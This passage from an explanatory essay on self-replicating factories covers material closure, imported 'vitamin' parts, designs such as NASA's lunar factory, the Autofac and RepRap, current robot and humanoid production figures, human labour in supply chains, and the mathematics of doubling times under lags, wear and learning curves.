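where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the plant recovers. Lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron, so at 93 percent recovery, a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million. A factory that was just 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms. The NASA design uses aluminium wire, with spun basalt for insulation.

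If the plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil (the one with the highest R) determines the total. A factory with the 84 elements that American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The lunar factory uses 18 elements and would need 45. For a 100-tonne copy, that is 4,500 tonnes of soil instead of nearly 300,000. The first 90 percent of the materials takes only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and almost all the digging is for the last few percent.

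Closing the list of parts raises a similar difficulty. If the factory can't make a part, it needs another machine to make it, and that machine may contain new parts that require further machines. If each kind of part requires, on average, half of one new kind, a list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 and stops. If it requires 0.9 of a new kind, the list grows to 10,000, and at 1 or more it never ends. The team expected the list to end because machines use many of the same kinds of parts, such as shafts, motors and wires, but wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

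### What imported parts do to growth

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that factories that didn't replicate could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. The rest, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth. These are called "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that an animal needs but can't make.

If a factory can make a share c of its own mass, called its closure, each new tonne of factory needs 1 − c tonnes of imports, so each imported tonne yields 1/(1 − c) tonnes of factory. At 95 percent closure, one imported tonne is enough for 20 tonnes of factory. This greatly reduces the mass that rockets must carry, but growth still depends on whether imports keep pace.

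Suppose a 100-tonne factory with 95 percent closure could double its mass every year. It would need 5 tonnes of imports in the first year, 10 in the second and 2,560 in the tenth. If rockets could deliver at most 100 tonnes a year, the factory would double for five years and reach 3,200 tonnes. After that it could add only 2,000 tonnes a year, however large it became. The table gives the results for other levels of closure, with the same starting mass and import limit.

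| Closure by mass | Factory per imported tonne | Most it can add in a year | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 7,600 tonnes | 17,600 tonnes |
| 95% | 20 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | 13,200 tonnes | 33,200 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 42,800 tonnes | 142,800 tonnes |
| 100% | needs no imports | no fixed limit | 102,400 tonnes | about 105 million tonnes |

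Wear makes the limit stricter. If a tenth of the 95 percent factory wears out each year and the replacements need the same share of imports, the factory levels off at 20,000 tonnes.

A factory without full closure therefore fails the fixed-labour test. People make its imported parts, and a fixed number of people with fixed techniques can make only so many a year. The factory is a multiplier, like the one that needed a person to press a button for each copy. Raising closure from 95 to 97.5 percent halves the share of parts imported, which allows one more doubling, just as halving the share of tasks left to people does.

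Closure by mass can also badly understate how much work people still do. Suppose a tonne of factory takes 1,000 hours of human labour to make by ordinary methods, and 600 of those hours go into 50 kilograms of chips, bearings and instruments. A factory that makes everything else has 95 percent closure by mass but saves only 400 hours. The same workforce could then build about 1.7 times as much new factory each year, rather than the 20 times expected if labour fell in proportion to mass.

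Consumables are also easy to leave out of the calculation. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which works out mass budgets for manufacturing plants in space, requires these budgets to include pure reagents, process gases, electrodes and the reference samples used to calibrate instruments. A plant that recovers 99 percent of its acid on every pass must still replace the other 1 percent.

### Desert robots and a guided factory

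In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of machines that would get its materials and energy from desert soil, air and sunlight. They called the machines auxons, from the Greek for "to grow". Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes suitcase-sized robots running on ceramic tracks between solar panels, with different kinds for digging, hauling, making parts and assembling them. The colony would expand until it covered the area its owners wanted, then switch to supplying power, fresh water or carbon dioxide removal.

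Freitas and Merkle report a doubling time of three to six months. Each robot would be 10 to 30 centimetres long, with about one for every ten square metres. Lackner and Wendt built their chemistry around the ten most common useful elements in desert soil, so the colony wouldn't have to dig up much more than it used. They showed that ovens at up to 2,300 °C could in principle separate those elements without using any other elements as process chemicals, but not that the ten were enough to make the robots, sensors, crucibles and chip plant. Hot hydrogen would also tend to leak from the ovens and could explode in air.

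In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) doubts that engineers can build a fully autonomous factory in the foreseeable future and proposes one guided by people. It would have a power station, a plant for making materials, a plant for shaping and assembling them, and a transport system. Local soil and ore would supply the metals, plastics and fuel. People on Earth would run a lunar version remotely, and astronauts would run versions elsewhere. Earth would supply the most complicated parts, probably including solar cells, because they require layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

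Shubov estimates how quickly industrial machines produce their own weight in goods. A steel-pipe machine takes 2 days and nut-making machines take 10 to 26. A part usually passes through several machines, so Shubov puts the whole process of shaping and assembly at 12 to 20 days. This isn't a doubling time for the factory, because it leaves out the mines, smelters and power stations that the process depends on. Shubov gives no figure for the doubling time or the seed mass.

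According to Shubov, the number of astronauts would rise by "a factor a little less than 2" each time the factory doubled. If the factor were 1.9, ten doublings would make the factory 1,024 times larger and the crew 613 times larger. With a fixed crew, growth would stop almost at once. The guided factory is a multiplier, and its control closure hardly improves as it grows.

### A machine shop in a box

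The Autofac, which the engineer Carl Feynman proposed in 2024, is a metal shed about a metre on each side. It weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and small machine tools. An AI system in a distant data centre would direct the work. People would load a 60-kilogram kit of steel castings, electronics and other supplies at one end, and about five weeks later a second Autofac would come out of the other end, along with some scrap and used lubricant.

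Feynman's estimate starts with the time a human machinist would need to build all the machines in a machine shop, which is about a year. The tools in the Autofac are a fifth of the usual size, which by his reckoning makes them five times as fast. Working around the clock speeds up the work by another factor of four, and the robots' clumsiness slows it by a factor of two. Multiplying a year by 1/5, 1/4 and 2 gives about five weeks, though no one has built an Autofac to check this.

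At first the Autofac would have no materials or energy closure, since people would supply the whole kit and three kilowatts of electricity. Later, groups of Autofacs would build wind turbines and a steel mill. For each new machine, people would then need to supply only a starter pack of about a kilogram, containing the electronics and other non-steel parts. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years.

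A billion starter packs would weigh about a million tonnes, which seems too low. By Feynman's own breakdown, an Autofac needs 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else. A steel mill can't make the fluids, and the 3.6 kilograms needed for a 60-kilogram kit wouldn't fit in a one-kilogram pack. Unless the Autofacs could recycle or replace the fluids, each new machine would need nearly five kilograms of imports.

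Control could run short even sooner, because the AI would send a question to a person whenever it couldn't solve a problem. If each copy needed an hour of help, 100 full-time workers could support only about 200,000 new Autofacs a year. Feynman recognises that the help available to each machine would have to fall exponentially. He proposes that every Autofac learn from every answer, but isn't sure how to update the AI fast enough.

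The table compares the proposals.

| Design | What goes in | Starting mass | Time to copy | What it can't make, or hasn't shown it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's constructor | Finished parts | Not given | Not given | Its parts and its energy |
| Moore's artificial living plant | Air, seawater, sand, sunlight | Not given | One year, as an example | No parts list to check |
| NASA's lunar factory | Lunar soil, sunlight | 100 tonnes | One working year, assumed | Chips and precision parts, at first |
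| Auxons | Desert soil, air, sunlight | Not given | Three to six months | Robots and equipment from ten elements |
| Shubov's guided factory | Local soil and ore, parts from Earth | Not given | Not given | Complicated parts and most of its control |
| Autofac | A 60-kilogram kit, electricity | 50 kilograms | About five weeks | Electronics, lubricant and, at first, steel |

### RepRap

People have built machines that make some of their own parts. The best-known is RepRap, a 3D printer that began as an open-source project in Bath, England. It builds objects from melted plastic, including the plastic parts of another RepRap. Sells's *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes printing a full set of these parts and assembling them into a working copy.

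The RepRap project says its printer can make 70 percent of itself. Builders have to get the rest elsewhere, and RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* lists motors, chips, circuit boards, wiring, the power supply, grease, nuts and bolts. A person then assembles everything, calibrates the new printer and loads it with plastic.

RepRap's *Doubling time* roughly estimates that printing the parts takes 36 hours. With assembly and calibration, a generation takes about a week. Given enough willing people and imported parts, one printer could become 4,096 in 12 weeks and more than 8 billion in 33. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimates that there were actually about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If they all descended from one printer, the number doubled about every 11 weeks.

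Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) gives the shortage of human time as the reason. The price of a set of printed parts fell from around $120 in 2012 to as little as $10 to $20 in 2016. At that price, printing sets for other people was no longer worth an owner's time, and most owners had bought their printers to make other things. RepRap is a multiplier in every respect, because people make the imported parts, assemble the copies and decide what to print.

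### One machine or a network

All these designs contain several specialised machines. Even von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller can reproduce only together. The RepRap project has not settled whether one versatile machine or a group of specialised ones would copy itself more cheaply, but the arithmetic of production favours a group spread over many sites.

Some equipment works only on a large scale. Molten steel loses heat too quickly in small batches, so Feynman guesses that a mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs that each needed a new kit every month. The smallest system that could make its own steel efficiently would therefore consist of thousands of Autofacs, a mill and a wind farm.

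Other equipment would sit idle most of the time in a small factory. If nuts make up 1 percent of a 100-tonne factory, each copy needs a tonne of them. On Shubov's figures, a one-tonne nut machine could make those in about 20 days. If the factory copied itself once a year, the machine would sit idle for the other 345 days, but 18 such factories could share it.

The raw materials may also be far apart. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes 20-tonne factory modules on the Moon that could achieve full materials closure only by adding material from asteroids. Each module would need 2 megawatts, about six times as much power per tonne as NASA's nominal figure.

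A network can also grow unevenly, adding nut machines or steel mills only when it needs them. No single part has to copy itself, provided the network as a whole can make more of every part.

### Chips and precision parts

One objection to small self-copying factories is that a modern machine depends on most of the industrial economy. A machine shop uses carbide cutters, specialised alloys, lubricants and electronics, each with its own chain of suppliers. Critics of the Autofac add that manufacturers chose these inputs because they work better or cost less, so replacing them with whatever a small factory can make would slow the factory down.

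There are fairly good methods for copying mechanical parts. A hardened steel tool can cut softer steel, and when it wears out a machinist can soften it, recut it and harden it again. Accuracy needn't decline from one generation to the next, because machinists developed ways between about 1750 and 1840 to make precise tools with less precise ones. But the steels that cut best contain uncommon metals, so these methods reduce the factory's imports but don't eliminate them.

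Chips are much harder to make. The usual solution is to import them, because they are light and the equipment that makes them is heavy. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so a cargo of chips weighing as much as one machine could equip about 35,000 machines. It would make sense to ship chips to a factory on the Moon for a long time before shipping a chip plant.

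*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) extends this into a plan for raising closure in stages. People would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first. Early machines would be simple and unable to copy themselves fully, but each generation would make a larger share of the next. The result would be at least 156 tonnes of self-sufficient, autonomous industry, 13 times the mass landed.

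Importing chips is a sound way to start, but it doesn't remove the limit on growth. A billion Autofacs would need a billion sets of electronics, so chip plants and their suppliers would have to expand and hire more workers. For growth to continue with a fixed workforce, machines would eventually have to run the chip industry too.

On Earth, that industry doesn't have to fit into a shed or a rocket. The world's factories, mines and power stations can already make everything they contain, including the equipment in chip plants. They lack full closure because they still depend on people for control and for the handwork that robots can't yet do.

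## How much human labour automated production needs today

Some machines that cut parts for industrial robots run without staff at night and on weekends. FANUC (2026), a Japanese maker of robots and machine tools, describes such a plant in its company profile. Robots load the cutting machines, and a monitoring system detects any loss of accuracy. In FANUC's robot factory, robots assemble more robots, which move automatically to a test area and run continuously before shipment.

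According to *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, an older announcement from the International Federation of Robotics, FANUC's factories contained thousands of robots and were building about 8,000 more every month. Counting only robots, the factories were therefore copying themselves in roughly a month. But the new robots went to car makers and other customers. Keeping them would probably not have raised output, because the factories already had capacity for 11,000 a month, so orders or parts must have been the limit.

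### What people still do in robot factories

In the plants that make FANUC's machine tools, people still assemble spindles and heavy parts with help from robots. FANUC also promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them, which takes more than 280 service locations and a stock of over 3 million spare parts. The group has 10,113 employees. If it still builds 8,000 robots a month, it produces nine or ten robots a year per employee, though they also make and service everything else FANUC sells.

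FANUC doesn't say how long its machines can run alone. Industrial Automation India, a trade publication, puts the limit at 30 days and adds that people remain essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. Even with 30-day runs, output would depend on the number of workers, as it did with weavers and looms. If each line ran alone for 30 days and then needed a day of servicing, one crew could look after at most 31 lines.

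Switching a factory line to a different product also takes human work. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so people had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. AI may remove much of this work, since robots trained on recordings of human operators can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

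The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 where humanoid robots help build more humanoids. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts the plant's capacity at 10,000 robots a year. At one robot every ten minutes, that would take about 1,670 hours, close to a year of single eight-hour shifts. A line that needed no workers could run all 8,760 hours of the year and, at the same rate, make more than 52,000. UBTECH's planned output therefore looks like that of a plant working human hours.

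The robots at Liuzhou unstack, load and carry materials alongside human operators. In the current phase, they only assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, according to *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026). UBTECH's competitor Unitree is probably less automated, since its share prospectus lists an $86 million factory that would "introduce automated assembly lines" (Unitree, 2026, unofficial translation).

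New capacity also needs new buildings. In March, FANUC (2026) announced that it would spend $90 million on land and a 78,000-square-metre building in Michigan, partly to make room for more robot production. Robots that assemble other robots can't yet dig a factory's foundations, wire the building or install its machines.

### Robot numbers and prices

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed just over 600,000 during the year, but the total rose by about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones.

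Forethought reported in May 2025 that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock had taken six years. Growth seems to have slowed since then. The International Federation of Robotics' latest total is a little more than double the total from seven years earlier, and if the stock grows by 9 percent a year, the next doubling will take eight years.

China accounts for most of the recent growth. It installed 295,000 robots in 2024, according to I-Connect007, and 354,000 in 2025. The rest of the world installed about 246,000 in both years. Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) attributes China's demand mainly to electronics, cars, and metal and machinery. It also quotes the Federation's president, who credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Outside China, the Federation expects demand from companies that are short of workers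 or moving production back to high-wage countries.

None of these causes involves robots making it possible to produce more robots. The metal and machinery industry, which includes the companies that make robots, installed only 22 percent of China's new robots. People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. According to I-Connect007, South Korea has 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or about eight workers per robot. Germany has about 22 workers per robot and China about 60.

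The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though nobody knows exactly how many there are. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The research firm IDC counts almost 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a lower count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000.

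Like the spread of RepRap printers, this growth depends on people assembling the machines and making their parts, so it fails the fixed-labour test. Few of the humanoids could help with production anyway. Counterpoint estimates that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. Factories therefore received around 3,000 humanoids in six months, compared with roughly 300,000 industrial robots in a typical half-year. Counterpoint's total for the year passed 38,000 by the end of September, but Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the latest growth to robots serving the public in venues such as parks and shops.

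| Robots | Number | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, worldwide | Over 600,000 installed in 2025 | About $31,000 in 2024 |
| Humanoids, worldwide | 13,000 to 18,000 shipped in 2025 | About $24,000 |
| Unitree's humanoids | Over 5,500 sold in 2025 | About $25,000, down from $85,000 in 2023 |
| UBTECH's full-size humanoids | 921 sold in the first half of 2026 | About $95,000 |

Most of these prices are total sales divided by the number of robots. For industrial robots, total sales are the record $16.7 billion reported in the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), assumed here to be for 2024. The lower count of humanoids for 2025 comes from TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The higher count and the sales figure are IDC's, reported in Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid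 robot market in 2025* (2026). Unitree's prices come from its prospectus, as reported by Robotics and Automation News (2026), and UBTECH's sales come from Gasgoo's report on the Liuzhou plant.

The cheapest humanoids are small. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for Unitree's G1, which is the size of a child. UBTECH's full-size industrial models cost about seven times as much, but price is probably not what keeps them out of factories. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A $95,000 robot would still take only about 19 weeks. If UBTECH's robots could do everything a factory worker does, the company would surely have had orders for far more than 921 in six months.

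### Labour beyond the factory floor

A robot maker's payroll doesn't include the people who mined the copper in the motors, made the chips in the controller and built the factory. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by Counterpoint's count, had built 20,000 robots by September 2026. The company describes supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance as separate challenges from building a working prototype in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

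A factory can therefore have a small wage bill and still depend on a great deal of labour. Suppose every company in a robot's supply chain spends 10 cents of each dollar of sales on its own workers and 80 cents on supplies, and keeps 10 cents for equipment and profit. For each dollar that a customer pays for a robot, the robot maker pays its workers 10 cents. Its suppliers receive 80 cents and pay their workers 8 cents of that. The next suppliers down the chain pay 6.4 cents, and so on. The total is

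10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 cents

so labour is half the price of the robot, although no company spends more than a tenth of its income on wages. If the robot maker then automated every job in its own factory, 40 of the 50 cents would remain. The same number of workers across the whole chain could make only 25 percent more robots.

Estimates for real supply chains are scarce. Forethought puts human labour at "very roughly half" of the cost of producing physical capital, but doesn't show how it got this figure or separate robots from data centres. Half may be too low, because some of the money spent on equipment pays for machines that people helped to build. Wages can also understate the hours people work, because a dollar pays for more hours in a mine in a poor country than in a Japanese robot plant.

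Data centres are an even clearer case, because few people work in one once it is running. Even if a robot replaced the last technician, building the next data centre would depend just as much on builders, electricians and chip-plant workers. The fixed-labour test has to include all of them, because any group whose work machines can't do would limit growth.

### Software written by AI

AI-written software is the clearest current multiplier. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but they still have to direct and check the AI systems that write it.

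Writing code with AI is much like weaving with a power loom. If an engineer uses AI to produce ten times as much code in the same hours, they have at most a tenth as much time for each line. The gain in useful software may be less than tenfold, because an AI may write ten lines where a person would have written two.

With the same number of engineers and models of the same quality, a company could still get more code by running more copies of its AI. Output would eventually level off, when the engineers had no time to direct or check more work. Newer models might need less supervision, but the fixed-labour test excludes such improvements in technique.

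Binder thinks today's AI agents are still clumsy, and compares watching Anthropic's AI model Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Binder's attempts to automate their own job as a researcher have also failed so far.

To pass the test, AI would first have to do all the work unsupervised, including choosing what to build, checking the results and fixing whatever goes wrong. A company could then produce more software without hiring anyone, as long as it could get more computers. Copying an AI model takes very little time, but every copy needs chips and electricity to run.

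Machines would therefore also have to make the chips, build the data centres and power stations, mine the materials and repair all the equipment. Until they can, the number of AI copies running would still depend on how many chips people could help to make, even if AI wrote all of the world's software.

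## How to calculate a doubling time

If machines could do every job in a robot's supply chain, growth would depend on how quickly the whole system could copy itself. By the simplest estimate, a factory that builds one copy of itself a year has a doubling time of one year. But the actual doubling time may differ because copies may start work earlier or later than the estimate assumes, machines wear out, and their owners want some of the output.

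The copying time depends on how fast the machines work relative to how much there is to copy. Hall points out in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that redesigning a machine to build twice as fast doesn't speed up growth if the new design is also twice as complex. Specialised tools can help because they are simpler and faster than general-purpose ones, as long as they all have enough work.

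Freitas and Merkle show that a factory can also grow faster by putting each part of a copy to work as soon as it is ready. If the first half of the copy starts work after six months, the year ends with 2.25 factories' worth of equipment instead of 2. Dividing the copy into quarters gives 2.44, and ever smaller parts bring the total closer to e, or about 2.718. This limit is continuous compounding at a growth rate of 1 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 years, or about eight months. After 20 years, continuous compounding gives about 485 million factories, compared with about a million if each copy starts work only when it is complete.

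Production also grows faster if each factory finishes one copy before starting another. A factory that worked on two at once would need two years to turn itself into three factories, which is growth by a factor of 1.73 a year instead of 2.

### Copies that need time to mature

A new factory may need a year of testing and adjustment before it can build anything. One factory then becomes two after a year but only three after two years, because the first copy can't build anything during its first year. The totals run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. Each year's total is the previous year's total plus one new copy from every factory that was at least a year old when the year began.

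These are the Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio between neighbours settles at 1.618, the positive solution of

x² = x + 1

After ten years there are 144 factories instead of 1,024. The growth rate is the natural logarithm of 1.618, or 0.481 per year, and the doubling time is 1.44 years. If copies need two years to mature, the equation becomes x³ = x² + 1. The stock then grows by a factor of 1.466 a year and takes 1.8 years to double.

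### Wear, consumption and breakdowns

When every part starts work immediately, the growth rate is

λ = s·a − δ

where a is the amount of new capital that a unit of capital can build in a year, s is the reinvestment share and δ is depreciation. If a is 1, the owner reinvests everything and nothing wears out, the doubling time is the eight months already calculated. Depreciation of 5 percent a year adds only about two weeks. If the owner also consumes half the output, λ falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years.

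Running the machines for longer hours raises a, but it may also raise δ. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series that calculates growth rates for a fully automated economy, notes that buildings and pipelines weather at about the same rate regardless of use, while moving parts wear roughly in proportion to output. Doubling the factory's hours and output would raise λ from 0.45 to 0.95 if wear depended on age, or to 0.90 if it depended on use.

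Freitas and Merkle calculate a population's growth rate as the birth rate minus the death rate, so the growth rate is negative if machines fail faster than they copy themselves. Suppose a machine takes a year to copy itself but lasts nine months on average, with the same risk of failure at any age. The birth rate is 1 per year and the death rate is 1/0.75, or 1.33, so the growth rate is −0.33 per year. A hundred machines would shrink to about 50 in two years and 25 in four.

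Machines that each make one copy and then break only replace themselves. If each makes one copy a year for two years and then breaks, the population grows by a factor of 1.618 a year, the same as for factories that need a year to mature. The factor is 1.839 if they last three years and 1.966 if they last five, close to the factor of 2 for machines that never break.

### Why construction lags matter more at high speed

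The **construction lag**, written τ, is the delay between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. If r is the growth rate without a lag, the capital coming into use now depends on how much capital existed τ years ago:

dK/dt = r·K(t − τ)

For capital growing at a steady rate λ, this becomes

λ·e^(λτ) = r

*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates an r of 0.79 per year for a fully automated American economy, which would double in 0.88 years without a lag. With a lag of half a year, the formula gives a λ of 0.59 and a doubling time of 1.2 years. At that rate capital grows by 34 percent in half a year, so the capital that produced today's new machines was only about three quarters as large as today's stock, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59. The series gets almost the same result, 0.58, when it applies a half-year lag throughout its detailed model.

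A half-year lag corresponds to roughly a year of construction. Builders commit materials gradually, so the foundations may be laid a year before the factory opens and the last machines installed just before it does. The average lag is therefore about half the construction time.

The next table shows what happens to the doubling time with a half-year lag as r rises.

| Growth rate without a lag (r) | Doubling time without a lag | Doubling time with a half-year lag |
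|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per year | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.79 per year | 0.88 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 per year | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 10 per year | 25 days | 95 days |
| 100 per year | 2.5 days | 44 days |

More productive machines build a larger batch of new ones, but the batch still takes half a year to start work. By then a fast-growing economy is much larger than when construction began, so the batch adds a smaller percentage to it. Raising r from 10 to 100 therefore only about halves the doubling time.

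When the growth rate r is 0.79, doubling the machines' productivity raises it by 65 percent, while halving the lag raises it by 14 percent. When r is 10, doubling productivity raises it by 32 percent and halving the lag raises it by 45 percent. An economy that already grows very quickly would therefore gain more from building machines faster than from designing more productive ones.

A lag can also make growth uneven, because a burst of construction produces a burst of new capacity later, which can support another burst of construction. Bambi (2008) proves in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* that a Y = AK economy with a construction lag has a single steady growth path and approaches it in waves. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), which sets out Bambi's model, traces irregularities in today's capital to irregular investment in the past. The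 formula for λ gives the growth rate once these waves have died down, so it could be quite inaccurate for the first few years.

Wear, consumption and a lag fit into one equation:

λ + δ = s·a·e^(−λτ)

If a is 1, half of output is reinvested, depreciation is 5 percent and the lag is half a year, λ is 0.37 per year. The doubling time is then 1.9 years, nearly three times the original eight months, mostly because half of output is consumed.

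### When to stop copying

Machines that only copy themselves are no use to an owner who wants chairs. Suppose that each factory can produce either one copy of itself or one batch of chairs in a year, and that copies start work when they are complete. If every factory splits its time equally, each copy takes two years, so the owner has 32 factories after ten years and has received 31 batches of chairs. (There would be 58 factories if half-finished copies could already work.)

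If the factories only copy themselves for nine years, there are 512 of them, and they can make 512 batches of chairs in the tenth year. The owner ends up with 16 times as many factories and over 16 times as many chairs, but has to wait nine years for the first chair. Annual colonies of wasps and bumblebees appear to follow a similar schedule. They raise only workers until about one generation before the end of the season, then only queens and males.

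For a job of known size, Hall calculates the best time to switch. Let J be the number of copying times that one machine would need to do the job alone. After k rounds of copying there are 2^k machines, so the total time, measured in copying times, is

k + J/2^k

A job that would take one factory J years takes k + J/2^k years if the factory and its descendants first spend k years copying themselves, doubling in number each year. The total is shortest when 2^k equals 0.69 × J, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, as in the doubling-time formula. For example, a job that would take one factory 1,000 years takes just under 11 years, including nine years of copying.

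Hall applies the rule to a hypothetical robot arm that builds objects atom by atom and can copy itself in 28 hours. Working alone, the arm would need over 600 years to build a manufacturing system 200,000 times its own size. If the arm and its copies first went through 17 rounds of copying, the whole job would take three weeks.

Owners may also want to limit copying because of defects. In *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems* (1983), the NASA engineers Darbro and von Tiesenhausen assume that every replication makes a faulty copy more likely. They consider machines that make a fixed number of copies, one after another, and then switch permanently to making useful products.

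If each machine can make only two copies, the number of machines built in each period is the sum of the numbers built in the previous two, so these are Fibonacci numbers again. The total after six periods is 33 machines, compared with 64 under unlimited copying. A limit on copies alone still allows many generations in the earliest branches, so more errors can accumulate. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen therefore also consider a limit on the number of generations. With two copies each and three generations of descendants, the total stops at 15 machines.

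In a larger example, each machine makes four copies and there are three generations of descendants. The total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 machines, which take 12 periods to build. Unlimited copying would have produced 4,096 machines by then, but these machines start making products much sooner. After seven periods, 39 of the 52 machines built so far are making products.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe NASA's lunar factory, would let demand decide. The factory would grow until its capacity matched demand, make products until demand rose, and then grow again. If all its equipment helped with each expansion, they calculate, it could produce about a million tons a year after ten years. After 18 years it could produce over 4 billion, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time. (Their formula actually gives about 3.7 billion.)

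### When copying itself gets faster

So far r has stayed constant. If machines also get better at making machines, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the cost of replication, measured in machine time, halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take 0.75. The total is

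3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

The formula implies that the stock of machines doubles an unlimited number of times within those six years, so the stock would be infinite by the end of them.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, gives a general condition for exponential growth. In its model, α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. Let q be the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when the capital used in research rises by 1 percent. Growth is exponential if α + q equals 1. It slows down if the sum is less than 1, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if the sum is greater than 1.

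If α is one third and q is also one third, the estimate that Trammell and Korinek use, the sum is two thirds and growth slows down. Full automation raises α to 1, so any steady improvement in technique takes the sum above 1. Explosive growth looks almost inevitable here only because the model assumes that technique can keep improving forever.

No physical system could follow the six-year schedule to the end. With about two days left, the stock would have doubled 30 times and be a billion times its original size. The next doubling would have to produce another billion factories in under nine hours, along with the materials and energy for them.

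A construction lag alone rules out the infinite result. If new machines can't start work until a month after construction begins, everything that starts next month has to come from a finite amount of capital that already exists. In the six-year example, if the doubling time stopped falling at one month, the stock would double about 16 times by the end of the sixth year, reaching roughly 90,000 times its original size.

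Hall reaches a similar limit with what he calls "Zeno's Factory", a series of designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last but able to copy itself in half the time. Each design makes two rounds of copies and then builds one machine of the next design. The first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50 and the third 25, so the whole series takes about 200 hours, however many designs it contains. By about the 25th design, the machines would be copying themselves in milliseconds, and designs much beyond that could not get materials, energy and instructions fast enough. The engineers would run out of designs well before then, because they would need nearly all of them ready at the start.

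Space can also slow growth. Freitas and Merkle describe identical six-sided factories that place their copies next to themselves. Neighbours soon surround the factories in the middle, so doubling stops after five generations and only the factories at the edge can keep copying. Freitas and Zachary had argued in 1981 that roads and conveyors could keep the middle supplied. Owners could also ship copies to new sites, which would postpone the problem until those sites filled up.

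### What learning curves can tell us

Engineers often describe falling costs with a learning curve, in which a product's cost drops by a fixed percentage each time the total number made doubles. Halving the cost every three doublings means a drop of about 21 percent per doubling. If replication time fell in the same proportion, but smoothly instead of in steps, the formula would reach infinity after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by that percentage. The table assumes a first doubling time of one year.

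| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 | 20 years |
| 10% | 6.6 | 10 years |
| 20% | 3.1 | 5 years |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.3 years |

The date depends heavily on the learning rate, and the data on robots are too weak to determine that rate. Unitree's average humanoid price fell by about 71 percent between 2023 and 2025. That is a fall of 22 percent per doubling if the company's total production doubled five times over that period, or 12 percent if it doubled ten times. Some of the drop may come from selling smaller robots, which are cheaper to make but can't do the same work.

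Industrial robots have a longer record, but their stock takes six to eight years to double, so two decades of data cover only about three doublings. Prices are also an imperfect guide to how fast machines could copy themselves, because a robot can become cheaper without taking less machine time to build, for example when its maker finds cheaper workers or accepts a lower profit.

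## How fast a fully automated industrial economy could double

To calculate a doubling time, one must know how much new capital a unit of capital can build in a year. In a whole economy, that depends on thousands of factories that supply one another. Economists can use data that governments already collect to estimate how quickly all of these factories could expand together.

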